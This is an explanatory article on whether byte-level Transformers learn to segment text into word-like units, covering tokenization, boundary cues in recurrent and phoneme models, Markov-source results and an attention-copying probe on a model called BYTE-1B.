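# Do Transformers trained on raw bytes learn to segment text? Evidence, methods of detection and uses

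## What does a tokenizer do, and what would it mean for a model to learn one?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything that comes before it. For most models, the pieces are tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a word ending or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts every text into tokens from a list fixed before training begins, so the network has no part in choosing them. Some researchers leave the tokenizer out and train the network on raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Transformers, the standard design for language models, gather short stretches of text at single positions when trained this way, somewhat as a tokenizer would have done beforehand. Whether this counts as learning a tokenizer depends on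 what a tokenizer does and on what we mean by "learn".

### Bytes and characters

A byte is eight bits, so it has 256 possible values. Nearly all text on the web uses UTF-8, an encoding that *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) specifies as an internet standard. UTF-8 represents each character with one to four bytes. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation marks take one byte each, so in plain English text each byte is one character. Characters in other scripts take more than one byte. For example, 한국어, the Korean name for the Korean language, has three characters and takes nine bytes.

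UTF-8 marks the boundaries between characters. The first byte of a multi-byte character begins with as many 1 bits as the character has bytes, and each remaining byte begins with the bits 10. A program can therefore start anywhere in the stream and find the next character boundary. Word boundaries are not marked as reliably. English puts spaces between words, but Japanese and Chinese mostly don't, and no script marks the boundary between a stem and its suffix.

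### How byte-pair encoding builds its tokens

Many tokenizers rely on byte-pair encoding. Gage introduced it in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (1994) as a way to shrink files. The algorithm repeatedly finds the most common pair of adjacent bytes and replaces it everywhere with a byte that the file does not use. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) for translation systems, which had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle any others. Their version merges letters into longer strings and adds every merged string to the vocabulary.

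Their toy example has a training text of four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The procedure writes each word as separate letters plus an end mark, here a dot, and counts adjacent pairs. Several pairs tie at two occurrences. It merges "r" with the end mark first, then "l" with "o", then "lo" with "w", then "e" with "r·". Now suppose that the word *lower* turns up, which the training text did not contain. The tokenizer spells it out and replays the four merges in order:

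l o w e r · → l o w e r· → lo w e r· → low e r· → low er·

The result is two tokens, "low" and "er·", which happen to be a stem and a suffix, even though the procedure used only counts and no grammar. The only setting is the number of merges, and the vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. Later tokenizers often start from the 256 byte values instead of letters, so they can split any text. Wang and colleagues compare their byte model with a subword model that uses this kind of tokenizer, with 49,152 entries and an average of about 4.56 bytes per token.

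Sanders (2022), in *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, shows what one of OpenAI's tokenizers does to the sentence "tiktoken is great!". As bytes the sentence has 18 symbols. As tokens it has six:

| Token | Token number | Byte values |
|---|---|---|
| t | 83 | 116 |
| ik | 1609 | 105 107 |
| token | 5963 | 116 111 107 101 110 |
| (space)is | 374 | 32 105 115 |
| (space)great | 2294 | 32 103 114 101 97 116 |
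| ! | 0 | 33 |

A subword model receives only the middle column. The number 2294 contains no information about the letters in *great*, so the model has to learn spelling indirectly. A byte model receives the right-hand column without the row divisions, so it gets the spelling directly but has to infer any divisions itself.

Tokenizers also differ in where they divide the same text. Of the encodings that Sanders compares, one keeps "establishment" whole in *antidisestablishmentarianism*, while another splits it into "establish" and "ment". A nine-character Japanese birthday greeting becomes 14 tokens under the older encodings, several of which are only part of a character, and nine under the newer one. So there is no uniquely correct segmentation for a byte model to rediscover, and a model can have learned to segment even if its chunks (runs of neighbouring bytes treated as units) differ from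 a particular tokenizer's tokens.

### Positions, layers and the order of reading

A Transformer works on a row of positions, one for each input symbol. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for the symbol at each position. A byte model needs only 256 such vectors. The row of vectors then passes through a stack of layers. The vector at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state.

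Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. For position *i*, the network gives every position from the first through *i* a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to one. It multiplies a vector derived from each of those positions by that position's weight, sums the results and adds the sum to the state at *i*. A further step transforms each position's state separately. After the last layer, the network converts the state at *i* into probabilities for the symbol at *i* + 1, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the symbol that actually comes next. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, trained a plain network of this kind on bytes, with 40 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state.

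Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If position *i* could draw on position *i* + 1, the network could copy the next byte instead of predicting it. This restriction matters for much of the later evidence because it limits where the network can represent a whole word. In *great*, for example, the hidden state at "g" can reflect only that letter and whatever preceded the word, while at "r" it can also reflect "gr". Of the word's five positions, only the last, at "t", can hold the whole word, and training cannot change that. Positions after the word can hold it too, because they can look back. Even at "t", it is uncertain whether the word has ended, since it could continue as *greatly* or *greatest*.

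Choe and colleagues ran into this when they wanted a vector for a whole word. They appended a space to the word and used the activation at the space as its vector. They then compared the similarities between pairs of these vectors with human ratings of the same word pairs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.46 across seven test sets, using the best layer for each. Swivel, a method built to produce word vectors, reached 0.40 to 0.76 on the six sets for which they list its scores. So the activation at the space contains some information about the whole word, even though the network wasn't trained to represent words, but a good deal less than Swivel's vectors do.

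The order of reading therefore partly explains why an experimenter might find the fullest record of a word at its last byte. But the network does not have to combine the letters there. It could leave "g", "r", "e", "a" and "t" in five separate states and retrieve each one when a later prediction depends on it. A byte model has to construct any single vector for *great*, whereas a subword model with a token for the word starts with one.

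### Bits per byte

Byte and subword models make different numbers of predictions for the same text, so their average losses per prediction are not comparable. Researchers therefore spread the total loss over the bytes of the text. A symbol to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, and

bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ *p* over all symbols) ÷ (number of bytes in the text).

A lower score is better. Suppose a subword model gives the token "(space)great" a probability of 1/64. Encoding the token takes 6 bits, and it covers 6 bytes, so the score is 1 bit per byte. Now suppose a byte model, predicting the same string one byte at a time, gives probabilities of 1/2 to the space, 1/8 to "g", 1/2 to "r", 1/2 to "e", and practically 1 to "a" and to "t". These take 1, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 bits. The total is again 6 bits, or 1 bit per byte, because the six probabilities multiply to 1/64.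 Two models that assign a text the same probability get the same score, however many steps they take to predict it.

The same reasoning converts older, word-based scores to bits per byte. On the test set of Choe and colleagues, which has 159,658 words and 826,189 bytes, a competing word-based model had a perplexity of 23.0 per word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word, so the model needed log₂ 23.0, or about 4.52, bits per word. Multiplying by 159,658 and dividing by 826,189 gives 0.874 bits per byte. The 40-layer byte model also scored 0.874, so a byte model can match a model that receives whole words. This doesn't show that the byte model forms words internally, because the score measures only how well a model predicts.

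### Flat and hierarchical byte models

The network of Choe and colleagues is a flat byte model, meaning that it keeps one position per byte in every layer and has no built-in grouping. A hierarchical byte model groups bytes into chunks, runs its main layers on one vector per chunk and then expands the result back to bytes. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model. Hierarchical models have chunks by design, so the question of whether grouping arises on its own applies only to flat models.

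### Four things that "learning to segment" might mean

In the weakest sense, a model has learned a tokenizer if boundary information is *present* in its hidden states, meaning that a simple classifier can tell from the hidden state at a position whether a word or some other unit ends there. This is a low bar for ordinary English, where spaces mark most word ends, because a classifier that detects spaces will do well even if the network has learned nothing. The test is more informative where the bytes don't mark the boundary, such as in text without spaces or between "low" and "er" in "lower". Even there, the network may not use the information in any later step.

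A stronger reading is that the network *gathers* local context at certain positions. The state at the end of a chunk would then summarise the chunk, and later positions would attend to that state instead of to each letter. Attention weights are the obvious evidence, but they only show which positions the model attends to, not what information it gets from them. A large weight on the final "t" of *great* could mean that the model is retrieving a summary of the word, or only that it is retrieving the letter "t".

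A still stronger claim is that the gathered states *suffice*, so that later computation can run on them alone. To test this, one replaces the states of each chunk with a single vector after some layer, then runs the later layers on the shortened sequence. If the network performs as well as before, those layers did not need a separate state for each byte. Wang and colleagues include a pooling experiment of this kind because they accept that attention patterns cannot settle the question. If the original byte states can bypass the pooled layers and rejoin the computation afterwards, a good result shows that the pooled layers could work with less detail, but leaves open whether the whole network could.

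Finally, later computation in the unmodified network may *depend* on the gathered states. Sufficiency, which concerns what the network can do when rearranged, doesn't establish this, because a network might still perform well with pooling in certain layers if those layers contribute little to the task. To test dependence, a researcher changes the state at the end of one chunk and leaves the other states alone. In activation patching, for example, the researcher copies the vector at the end of *great* from one run into the corresponding position of a run on *small*. If the model then continues as it would after *great*, its later steps were relying on that vector.

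The claims rise in strength because each needs evidence beyond what supports the weaker ones, but they do not form a strict chain of implication. A network could depend heavily on the vector at the end of a word and still need the individual letters, for example to copy an unfamiliar name. It would then meet the claim of dependence but not that of sufficiency.

### What a tokenizer guarantees

Suppose that a flat byte model satisfied all four claims. It might still lack several things that a tokenizer has by construction.

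A tokenizer either places a boundary after the eighth byte of "tiktoken is great!" or it doesn't, whereas attention is a matter of degree. A later position might put most of its weight on the last byte of a word and spread the rest over the other letters, so where the chunk ends depends on a threshold that the researcher picks. The exact text can also always be recovered from a tokenizer's output, as OpenAI notes of byte-pair encoding, but a vector that summarises a word for prediction need not preserve its spelling.

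A tokenizer also has a fixed vocabulary, so every occurrence of token 2294 enters the network as the same vector. In a byte model, the hidden state at the end of *great* already includes information from earlier in the text, so it will generally differ from one sentence to the next. There may therefore be no list of learned tokens, but the model could still learn a segmentation without one. Pagnoni and colleagues reserve the word "token" for groups from a finite list fixed before training, and their own model runs on byte groups that don't come from such a list.

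A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, whereas a network might group bytes one way in its tenth layer and another way in its twentieth. But the same word can get different tokens in different texts. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* shows that the tokens for *red* depend on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. Byte-pair encoding can also split the same opening differently depending on what follows, as Pagnoni and colleagues point out. With the toy merges above, the "e" in "lowe" is a token by itself, but in "lower" it joins the suffix. A network that reads from left to right can't revise its hidden states for "l", "o", "w" and "e" after reading the "r", so any regrouping has to take place at the "r" or later.

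## Why would predicting the next character teach a network where words end?

The next letter is much easier to predict inside a word than at the start of a new one. English text nearly always continues "grea" with "t", but the word after "great" could begin with almost any letter. A network that predicts characters will therefore make larger errors at the beginnings of words than inside them, and these differences help locate word boundaries even if the text has no spaces.

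### The rise in uncertainty at a boundary

The table below shows the probability a network might give each letter in the string "thedogran". The values are invented for illustration, and the second row shows them converted to bits.

| | t | h | e | d | o | g | r | a | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bits | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

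Encoding the string takes 20 bits, and the three letters that begin words account for 12 of them. Putting a boundary before every letter that takes more bits than both its neighbours divides the string into "the", "dog" and "ran".

This rule uses the loss, which can be computed only once the next letter has arrived. Entropy, the expected loss over all possible next letters, can be computed one step earlier. Suppose that after "thedo" the network assigns "g" a probability of 1/2 and three other letters 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, for an entropy of 1.75 bits. If after "thedog" it assigns sixteen letters 1/16 each, the entropy is 4 bits. The network computes these probabilities from its hidden state at the latest letter, so the state at "g" must already differ from the state at "o" in a way that reflects the possible end of a word.

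The cue marks places where text becomes hard to predict, which are not always word boundaries. In "losangeles", the "a" that begins *Angeles* may be easy to predict, because *Angeles* follows "los" so often. Conversely, if "dog" turns out to be the start of *dogma*, the "m" will be hard to predict even though no word has ended.

Word boundaries are a by-product of prediction that an observer can read from the network's output, but keeping track of them can also lower the network's loss. The letters "the" usually form a whole word, followed by a noun or adjective. In "clothe", the same letters end a verb, and "s" or "d" becomes likely. A network that tracks where the current word began can tell the two cases apart.

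In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the letters of an unsegmented sequence, as Goriely and Buttery recount in *BabyLM's First Words* (2025). A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden state. The network's error rose at the start of each new word, and Elman concluded that the signal contains information that "could serve as a cue to the boundaries of linguistic units". Zellig Harris had proposed in 1955 that sounds are more predictable within units than across them, and in 1996 Saffran, Aslin and Newport found that eight-month-old infants use improbable transitions between syllables to segment speech.

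### Boundary units in recurrent networks

If tracking boundaries lowers the loss, some part of a trained network should respond to them. In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) looked for such a part in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information for longer. They trained one with 256 hidden units on seven million characters of English Wikipedia, with the spaces left in, and listed the five inputs that most activated each unit. One unit peaked at the ends of words and also at shorter words inside longer ones, such as "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly".

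The unit's activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the network gave to a space, so it does not seem to simply predict the next space. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez then trained a second LSTM to find morpheme boundaries from the first network's states (a morpheme is a smallest meaningful part, such as "drink" or "-ing"). They scored it by F1, which combines the share of proposed boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. The second LSTM reached 90.9 at actual word ends, 68.9 at boundaries inside words where a word could have ended, as in *drink+ing*, and 27.6 at boundaries where none could, as in *dis+like*. The first network seems to have learned about word ends, and found morphemes mainly where they look like words. Context also affected the predictions. The second LSTM put a boundary after "in" in *included* following "the English term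 propaganda", where the preposition *in* would fit, but not in *intensely* following "regions of", where the preposition would not fit.

Spaces marked nearly every word end in the training text, though, so the network didn't have to discover the boundaries. For *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) removed the spaces from Wikipedia text in English (2.3 billion words), German (819 million) and Italian (463 million), then trained LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on it. To find boundary units, they took 10,000 positions, half of them at the last letter of a word, and correlated each unit's activation with whether a word ended there. The best LSTM unit had a correlation of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian.

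They then compared two classifiers. One only sets a threshold on the activation of that best unit, while the other uses the full hidden layer. On ordinary running text they measured F1. In a stricter test, half of the positions were word ends, no test word had appeared in the classifier's training data, and they measured accuracy. The LSTM results were:

| | Running text, one unit (F1) | Running text, full layer (F1) | New words, one unit (accuracy, %) | New words, full layer (accuracy, %) |
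|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 90.0 |
| German | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Italian | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5 | 82.9 |

One hidden unit out of a thousand or more thus carries most of the layer's information about word ends. The simpler recurrent networks concentrated this information less: their full layers scored 85.0 to 91.5 on running text, but their best single units scored only 65.6 to 71.3.

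The unit also responded to things other than words. In English it separated "co-" from "produced" and placed a false boundary after "but" in the surname *Buttrich*. In German it divided *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task") into "haupt", "auf" and "gabe". In Italian it did not respond inside the fixed three-word phrase *in seguito a* ("following"). Hahn and Baroni examined the 30 places where the German unit most often missed a boundary. Twenty-four were sequences of common function words that could pass for one word, such as *bis zu* ("up to"), and three were city names such as *Los Angeles*. The unit's false boundaries marked off prefixes, suffixes and parts of compounds, but some were plain mistakes, such as separating "sie" ("she") from the rest of *sieben* ("seven"). These are largely the errors one would expect from a detector that tracks predictability and cannot look ahead.

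Hahn and Baroni kept the punctuation in the training text because they reasoned that it resembles pauses and intonation in speech. This left some word boundaries marked, since every comma or full stop comes at the end of a word. The network still had to generalise from these boundaries to the much larger number of unmarked ones.

### Phoneme models in 31 languages

Goriely and Buttery's experiments address the question more directly because they used Transformers rather than recurrent networks. They trained small GPT-2-type models on speech to and around children in 31 languages, represented as phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. They removed word boundaries but kept a marker at the end of each utterance. The smallest models had two layers and trained on 100,000 phonemes, or about 20,000 words. Fewer languages had larger datasets, and only English had enough data for the largest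 model, which trained on 18 million phonemes.

Goriely and Buttery tested four cues: the loss, the entropy, the rank of the actual next phoneme among the network's predictions, and the probability of an utterance ending. The last works because utterances end only where words end, so a network that has learned what precedes the end of an utterance will also assign a higher probability to an utterance ending at other word ends. Christiansen, Allen and Seidenberg had observed this in a recurrent network in 1998. For each cue, Goriely and Buttery placed boundaries at peaks, above a threshold, or wherever the cue rose by more than a set amount. They also trained a linear classifier on the final layer, using Hahn and Baroni's stricter test.

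In all 31 languages, both the cues and the classifier did significantly better than they did on an untrained network. The classifier improved up to about 180,000 words of training data and little after that. The cue that gave the best segmentation varied by language:

| Phonemes in training | Languages | Utterance end best | Entropy best | Loss best | Rank best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
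| 700,000 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 million | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 million | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utterance-end cue worked better than entropy at every data size in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. With 700,000 phonemes, entropy worked better in Dutch, German, Italian, Korean and Spanish. So Elman's cue works across many languages, but the utterance-end cue, which depends on explicit marks in the data, works better in most of them.

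Interpreting these scores, and earlier ones, requires comparing them with scores from untrained networks. Hahn and Baroni took 50% as chance in their balanced test, but a classifier on an untrained network reached 51% in French and 68% in Italian. The Italian score was higher because four vowels end 84% of Italian words in the data, so the classifier could rely on the identity of the last phoneme. The true baseline for Hahn and Baroni's Italian score of 82.9% may therefore also be well above 50%. Word length also distorts the cue-based scores, because random boundaries are often correct when words are short. Untrained networks had an F1 of 20 in Quechua, whose words average 6.2 phonemes, and 55 in Cantonese, whose words average 2.4. Differences in scores between languages are therefore weak evidence of which network learned more, and it is safer to compare trained and untrained networks in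 the same language.

### Why a Transformer can fail on raw symbols

The mechanism assumes that the network learns to use context. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, report a case in which Transformers did not learn to do so. They generated data from Markov sources of order *k*, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last *k* symbols. In their main example the symbols are 0 and 1, and each symbol differs from the one two places earlier with probability 0.8. A predictor that uses this rule needs about 0.72 bits per symbol, while a unigram predictor, which ignores context and gives each symbol a probability equal to its overall frequency, needs 1 bit.

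Transformers that read the raw symbols stayed at the unigram loss at every depth, width and number of attention heads (parallel attention operations within a layer) the researchers tried. When the researchers first encoded the data using byte-pair encoding with a vocabulary of only ten tokens, the loss approached the optimum, even in models with up to 70 times fewer parameters.

The tokenized models had not learned to use context either. They predicted nearly the same distribution over tokens at every position. This works because a token has context built into it. Consider the simpler source in which each symbol tends to differ from its immediate predecessor. The token "0101" contains three transitions, and a model that gives the token its correct overall frequency has accounted for all three. It misses only the transition from the previous token. If every token has *r* symbols, the best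 unigram predictor over tokens therefore needs

bits per symbol = *h* + (*H* − *h*) / *r*,

where *h* is the optimal loss and *H* the unigram loss on raw symbols. With *h* = 0.72 and *H* = 1, the result is 0.86 for two-symbol tokens, 0.79 for four and 0.75 for ten. Listing every ten-symbol string takes 1,024 tokens, but Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran prove that a dictionary built from frequent strings can come close to the optimum with far fewer.

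The earlier paper *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why training on raw symbols gets stuck at the unigram solution, where the network predicts each symbol from its overall frequency alone. For some first-order sources, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, the paper proves that a one-layer Transformer using the same vectors for input and output has a local minimum at this solution, meaning that no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Extra layers solved the problem. For higher-order sources, extra layers did not help, and the network learned the source only when the researchers restricted its attention to a short window of recent symbols.

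Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, give a more general reason. If a network's predictions, and their response to small weight changes, depend only on the last few symbols, training moves the network towards the best prediction those symbols allow. Once it makes that prediction, the gradient vanishes, even if a longer context would do better. They prove for a simplified two-layer Transformer that the gradient is close to zero at predictors that use too short a context. In their experiments with sequences where each symbol depended on the previous three, the loss levelled off near the values for zero, one and two symbols of context before it reached the optimum.

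In that account, networks learn in stages, pausing at each but eventually moving to the next. The source of Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran lacks the middle stage. Its odd-numbered and even-numbered symbols form two independent sequences, so the immediately preceding symbol carries no information about the next one. A network gains nothing by using the symbol one place back, which probably makes the useful symbol two places back harder to find. In English, however, even one preceding letter helps a great deal ("q" makes "u" likely), and two help more.

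### What later work disputes

Transformers can learn long dependencies without a tokenizer, so the failure is not a general limit. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained small models for longer on raw symbols. With one attention head per layer, two-layer models learned sources of order four, and three-layer models learned sources of order eight, the highest they tried. The sources had randomly drawn transition probabilities, which the model had to infer from the sequence it was reading. This doesn't directly overturn the earlier result, because short contexts usually help predict a random source, providing intermediate steps that the alternating source lacks. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent the required computation for a source of any order, but leaves open whether training will find it.

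One of the constructions in *Transformers on Markov Data* shows how a network might collect neighbouring symbols. In the first layer, each position adds the previous symbol to its own. In the second, it adds the pair held two places back, which makes four symbols, and a third layer makes eight. For a source of order *k*, the construction needs log₂(*k* + 1) layers, rounded up. It gathers symbols without segmenting them, because every position holds a sliding window of recent symbols and the end of a word is treated like any other position.

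Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026), in *Effective Context in Transformers*, find a cost of small symbols that remains even if training goes perfectly. They replace each symbol of a source with a block of *M* smaller ones and give the predictor a window that is *M* times as long. In one example, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* become 00, 01, 10 and 11. A predictor that sees only the bits 101 can't tell whether they end with a complete *b*, so that a new block comes next, or with the first half of a *c* or *d*. If the next bit were always 0 in one case and always 1 in the other, and both were equally common, the predictor would lose a whole bit that it could save by tracking the block boundaries. In general,

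extra loss per original symbol = missing history + *M* × *I*(position in block; next small symbol | visible window).

The term *I* is how many bits the position within the block would add about the next small symbol, beyond what the window already reveals. The missing-history term vanishes once the window covers more original symbols than the order of the source, but *I* can remain above zero. In one experiment, a Transformer trained on the smaller symbols did settle at a higher loss.

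Fesharaki and colleagues offer this as a reason why byte and character models may lag behind subword models. The same equation also measures the value of segmentation, meaning how much prediction would improve if the position within a unit were known. It applies to written words only by analogy, because the blocks in the theorem all have the same length while words vary, and because a network with a window of thousands of bytes can often infer the position from earlier text. UTF-8 already supplies most of the information about a byte's position within a character.

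### From Markov sources to text

Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran tested real text, but with simple counting models instead of Transformers. On five datasets, unigram predictors over the tokens of existing tokenizers had losses between 1.45 and 1.84, while a character model that used one preceding character had losses between 2.38 and 2.49. This shows that tokens help a model that ignores context, but not whether they help one that uses it, as large Transformers clearly do. A unigram predictor of English letters needs about four bits per letter, whereas the 40-layer byte model of Choe and colleagues needed 0.874 bits per byte.

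The segmentation experiments give more direct evidence. A network stuck at the unigram solution would produce the same probabilities at every position, so its entropy would stay constant. The entropy of the two-layer phoneme models varied, and their cues located word boundaries better than cues from untrained networks did. Even these small Transformers had therefore moved beyond the unigram solution on natural language.

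On Markov sources, the tokenized models mostly ignored their input, so their advantage must come from predicting several symbols in one step. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) separates the effects of input and output tokenization by letting the two differ in four-layer Transformers that learn to add three-digit numbers. Whether a number was one token or three digits affected performance mainly through the output. If this holds for language, a byte model could group its input well and still lack an advantage that subword models get from predicting whole chunks.

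This evidence establishes only one of the four claims about learning to segment, that boundary information is present, and for Transformers it does so with phonemes rather than bytes. An LSTM's state at the end of a word does contain a good deal about the word. From that state, Hahn and Baroni could tell German nouns from verbs with 89% accuracy after training a classifier on 20 examples. This doesn't show that a Transformer would also gather a word's information in one place, because a recurrent network has to carry everything forward in its running state, while a Transformer can leave each letter at its own position and retrieve it later. The evidence also doesn't show that later computation depends on the boundary units, because the researchers read the units' activations without changing them, a limit that applies to probes in general. Testing whether a byte Transformer gathers words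 at particular positions requires evidence about which positions it attends to.

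## Where does a byte model look when it copies text?

Copying is a useful test of where a network attends, because when a prompt repeats a phrase, the experimenter knows where each letter of the second occurrence can be found in the first. Wang and colleagues ran this test on BYTE-1B, their byte model with about one billion parameters, and found that it reads the first occurrence mainly near the ends of words instead of letter by letter. This result may not fully extend to other Transformers, because several parts of BYTE-1B combine neighbouring bytes before ordinary attention does.

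### The layers of BYTE-1B

BYTE-1B is a flat byte model with 28 layers and 1,792 numbers in each hidden state. Only seven of the layers use ordinary attention, also called softmax attention. Each of these layers compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights. The layer then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. Because it stores all earlier keys and values, it can retrieve information from one particular byte far back in the text.

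The other 21 layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent form of attention that Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) introduced in *Gated Delta Networks*. It stores no list of earlier positions. Instead, each head keeps one matrix *S* and updates it at every byte:

*S*ₜ = αₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ (*I* − βₜ *k*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ) + βₜ *v*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ

Here *k*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the key and value at the current byte, *I* is the identity matrix, and αₜ and βₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its input. The output is *S*ₜ multiplied by the query. If α and β are both 1, the update replaces whatever the matrix held for this key with the new value. A smaller α makes everything stored earlier fade. Because the matrix never grows, the stored pairs eventually interfere with one another. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 30.6% on six retrieval tasks with Gated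 DeltaNet alone and 37.0% with a softmax Transformer. Two hybrids that added softmax attention over a limited window reached 39.0% and 40.1%.

The queries, keys and values of a Gated DeltaNet layer also pass through a convolution, a weighted sum over the current position and those just before it. The convolution is normally four positions wide in subword models, but Wang and colleagues widened it to 16 for bytes, so the sum at each position includes the previous 15 bytes, or about three English words.

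### Hashed embeddings and training on groups

BYTE-1B receives more at each position than the byte itself. Its input vector at position *i* is an average of five vectors:

*e*ᵢ = ⅕ [*E*(byte *i*) + *E*₅(last 5 bytes) + *E*₆(last 6) + *E*₇(last 7) + *E*₈(last 8)]

*E* is the usual table of 256 byte vectors. Each of the other tables has 32,768 slots, but more than a trillion five-byte strings are possible. A fixed formula, the hash, therefore assigns each string to a slot, and many strings share one. At the "t" of *quiet*, the input already includes a vector for the whole string "quiet".

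Wang and colleagues adapted these hashed embeddings from the hierarchical model of Pagnoni and colleagues, who tested them in a one-billion-parameter version. Hashing lowered its loss from 0.850 to as little as 0.826 bits per byte. Without hashing, the model did better with five layers before it pooled bytes into chunks than with one (0.843 against 0.850). With hashing, one layer did better than five (0.822 against 0.844), as the rest could go to the part that turns chunks back into bytes. So the hashed embeddings seem to replace some of the local processing that layers would otherwise have to learn.

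For the first 30% of updates, Wang and colleagues used token-superposition training, a method from *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026). It divides the text into groups of four bytes, averages the four input vectors in each group, and runs the network on one position per group. For example, "quiet birds cross" begins with the groups "quie", "t bi", "rds " and "cros". From the first group, the network produces a single probability distribution, and the loss is the average negative log-probability of the next four bytes, "t", the space, "b" and "i". The distribution can't represent their order, so the best the network can do is give each of them a probability of 1/4. A model trained only this way would generate nonsense, so the remaining 70% of updates use ordinary next-byte prediction with the same weights.

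The method saves computation because the network processes four times as much text per position. Peng and colleagues used it on tokens in a model with ten billion parameters, about one billion of them active at a time. They reached a loss of 2.236 after 4,768 GPU-hours, while ordinary training reached 2.252 after 12,311. Under BYTE-1B's recipe, about 63% of the training text reached the network in groups. The groups don't follow word boundaries, so they don't teach the network where words end, but they do train its layers extensively on vectors that each represent several bytes.

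### How standard is this Transformer?

Wang and colleagues ask whether "standard Transformers" can learn the abstractions that a tokenizer provides, and they call their networks "vanilla" when discussing limitations. That description is defensible by the standards of 2026. Their mix of three Gated DeltaNet layers to one softmax layer comes from Qwen3.5, a family of released models, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Granite-4.0-H as other hybrids of recurrent and softmax layers. Hashed lookups have also spread. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a module that retrieves vectors for short sequences of tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks (*Let the Gate Decide*, 2026), and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses hashed embeddings (*NGM*, 2026). Engram has a gate that can suppress a retrieved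 vector when it doesn't fit the context, whereas BYTE-1B always adds its vectors to the input.

Nothing in BYTE-1B marks boundaries or merges positions once ordinary training begins, so the network must have learned any preference for word ends. However, parts of the design may encourage segmentation. The hashed embeddings, wide convolution and recurrent layers all combine nearby bytes at a single position, and the grouped phase of training rewards the network for using these mixtures. A positive result would therefore show that a flat network with strong local features gathers text at certain positions, but not that softmax attention and next-byte prediction are enough by themselves. The 40-layer byte model of Choe and colleagues, which had neither recurrent layers nor hashing, would be closer to a "standard" Transformer in the usual sense.

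### Induction heads and the diagonal

A Transformer can copy text without grouping bytes into larger units. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text contains A followed by B, and A then occurs again. An induction head at the second A attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next.

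Continuing the sequence A B … A with B takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each symbol into the position after it, so the state at B records that A came before. The second, the induction head, matches the current A against those records and finds B. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a head must attend to the symbol that followed the current one last time and make that symbol more likely. Random sequences are useful because the network can't predict them from what it learned in training.

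A grid can show where a model attends as it copies, with a row for each symbol of the copy and a column for each symbol of the source. An induction head attends to column 1 when it predicts the first symbol, column 2 when it predicts the second, and so on, which produces a diagonal line. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) shows such an "induction stripe" for a head of GPT-2, and *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores heads by how much attention lies along it. A byte model that copied letter by letter would produce the same diagonal, with one step per byte. If it read whole words from their last letters, several consecutive rows would share a column, and the grid would show short vertical bars.

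### The copying probe

Wang and colleagues gave BYTE-1B a prompt of the form "Your task is to copy the string: X. Now copy it: X". Because the input already included the second X, the network processed the whole prompt in one pass rather than generating the copy. The researchers recorded its attention at each position of the second X.

The researchers used ten phrases, each made of six five-letter English words. One phrase, "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", takes 35 bytes with spaces and 30 without. Because all the words are equally long, word ends fall at the same positions in every phrase, so the researchers can average the grids without blurring them.

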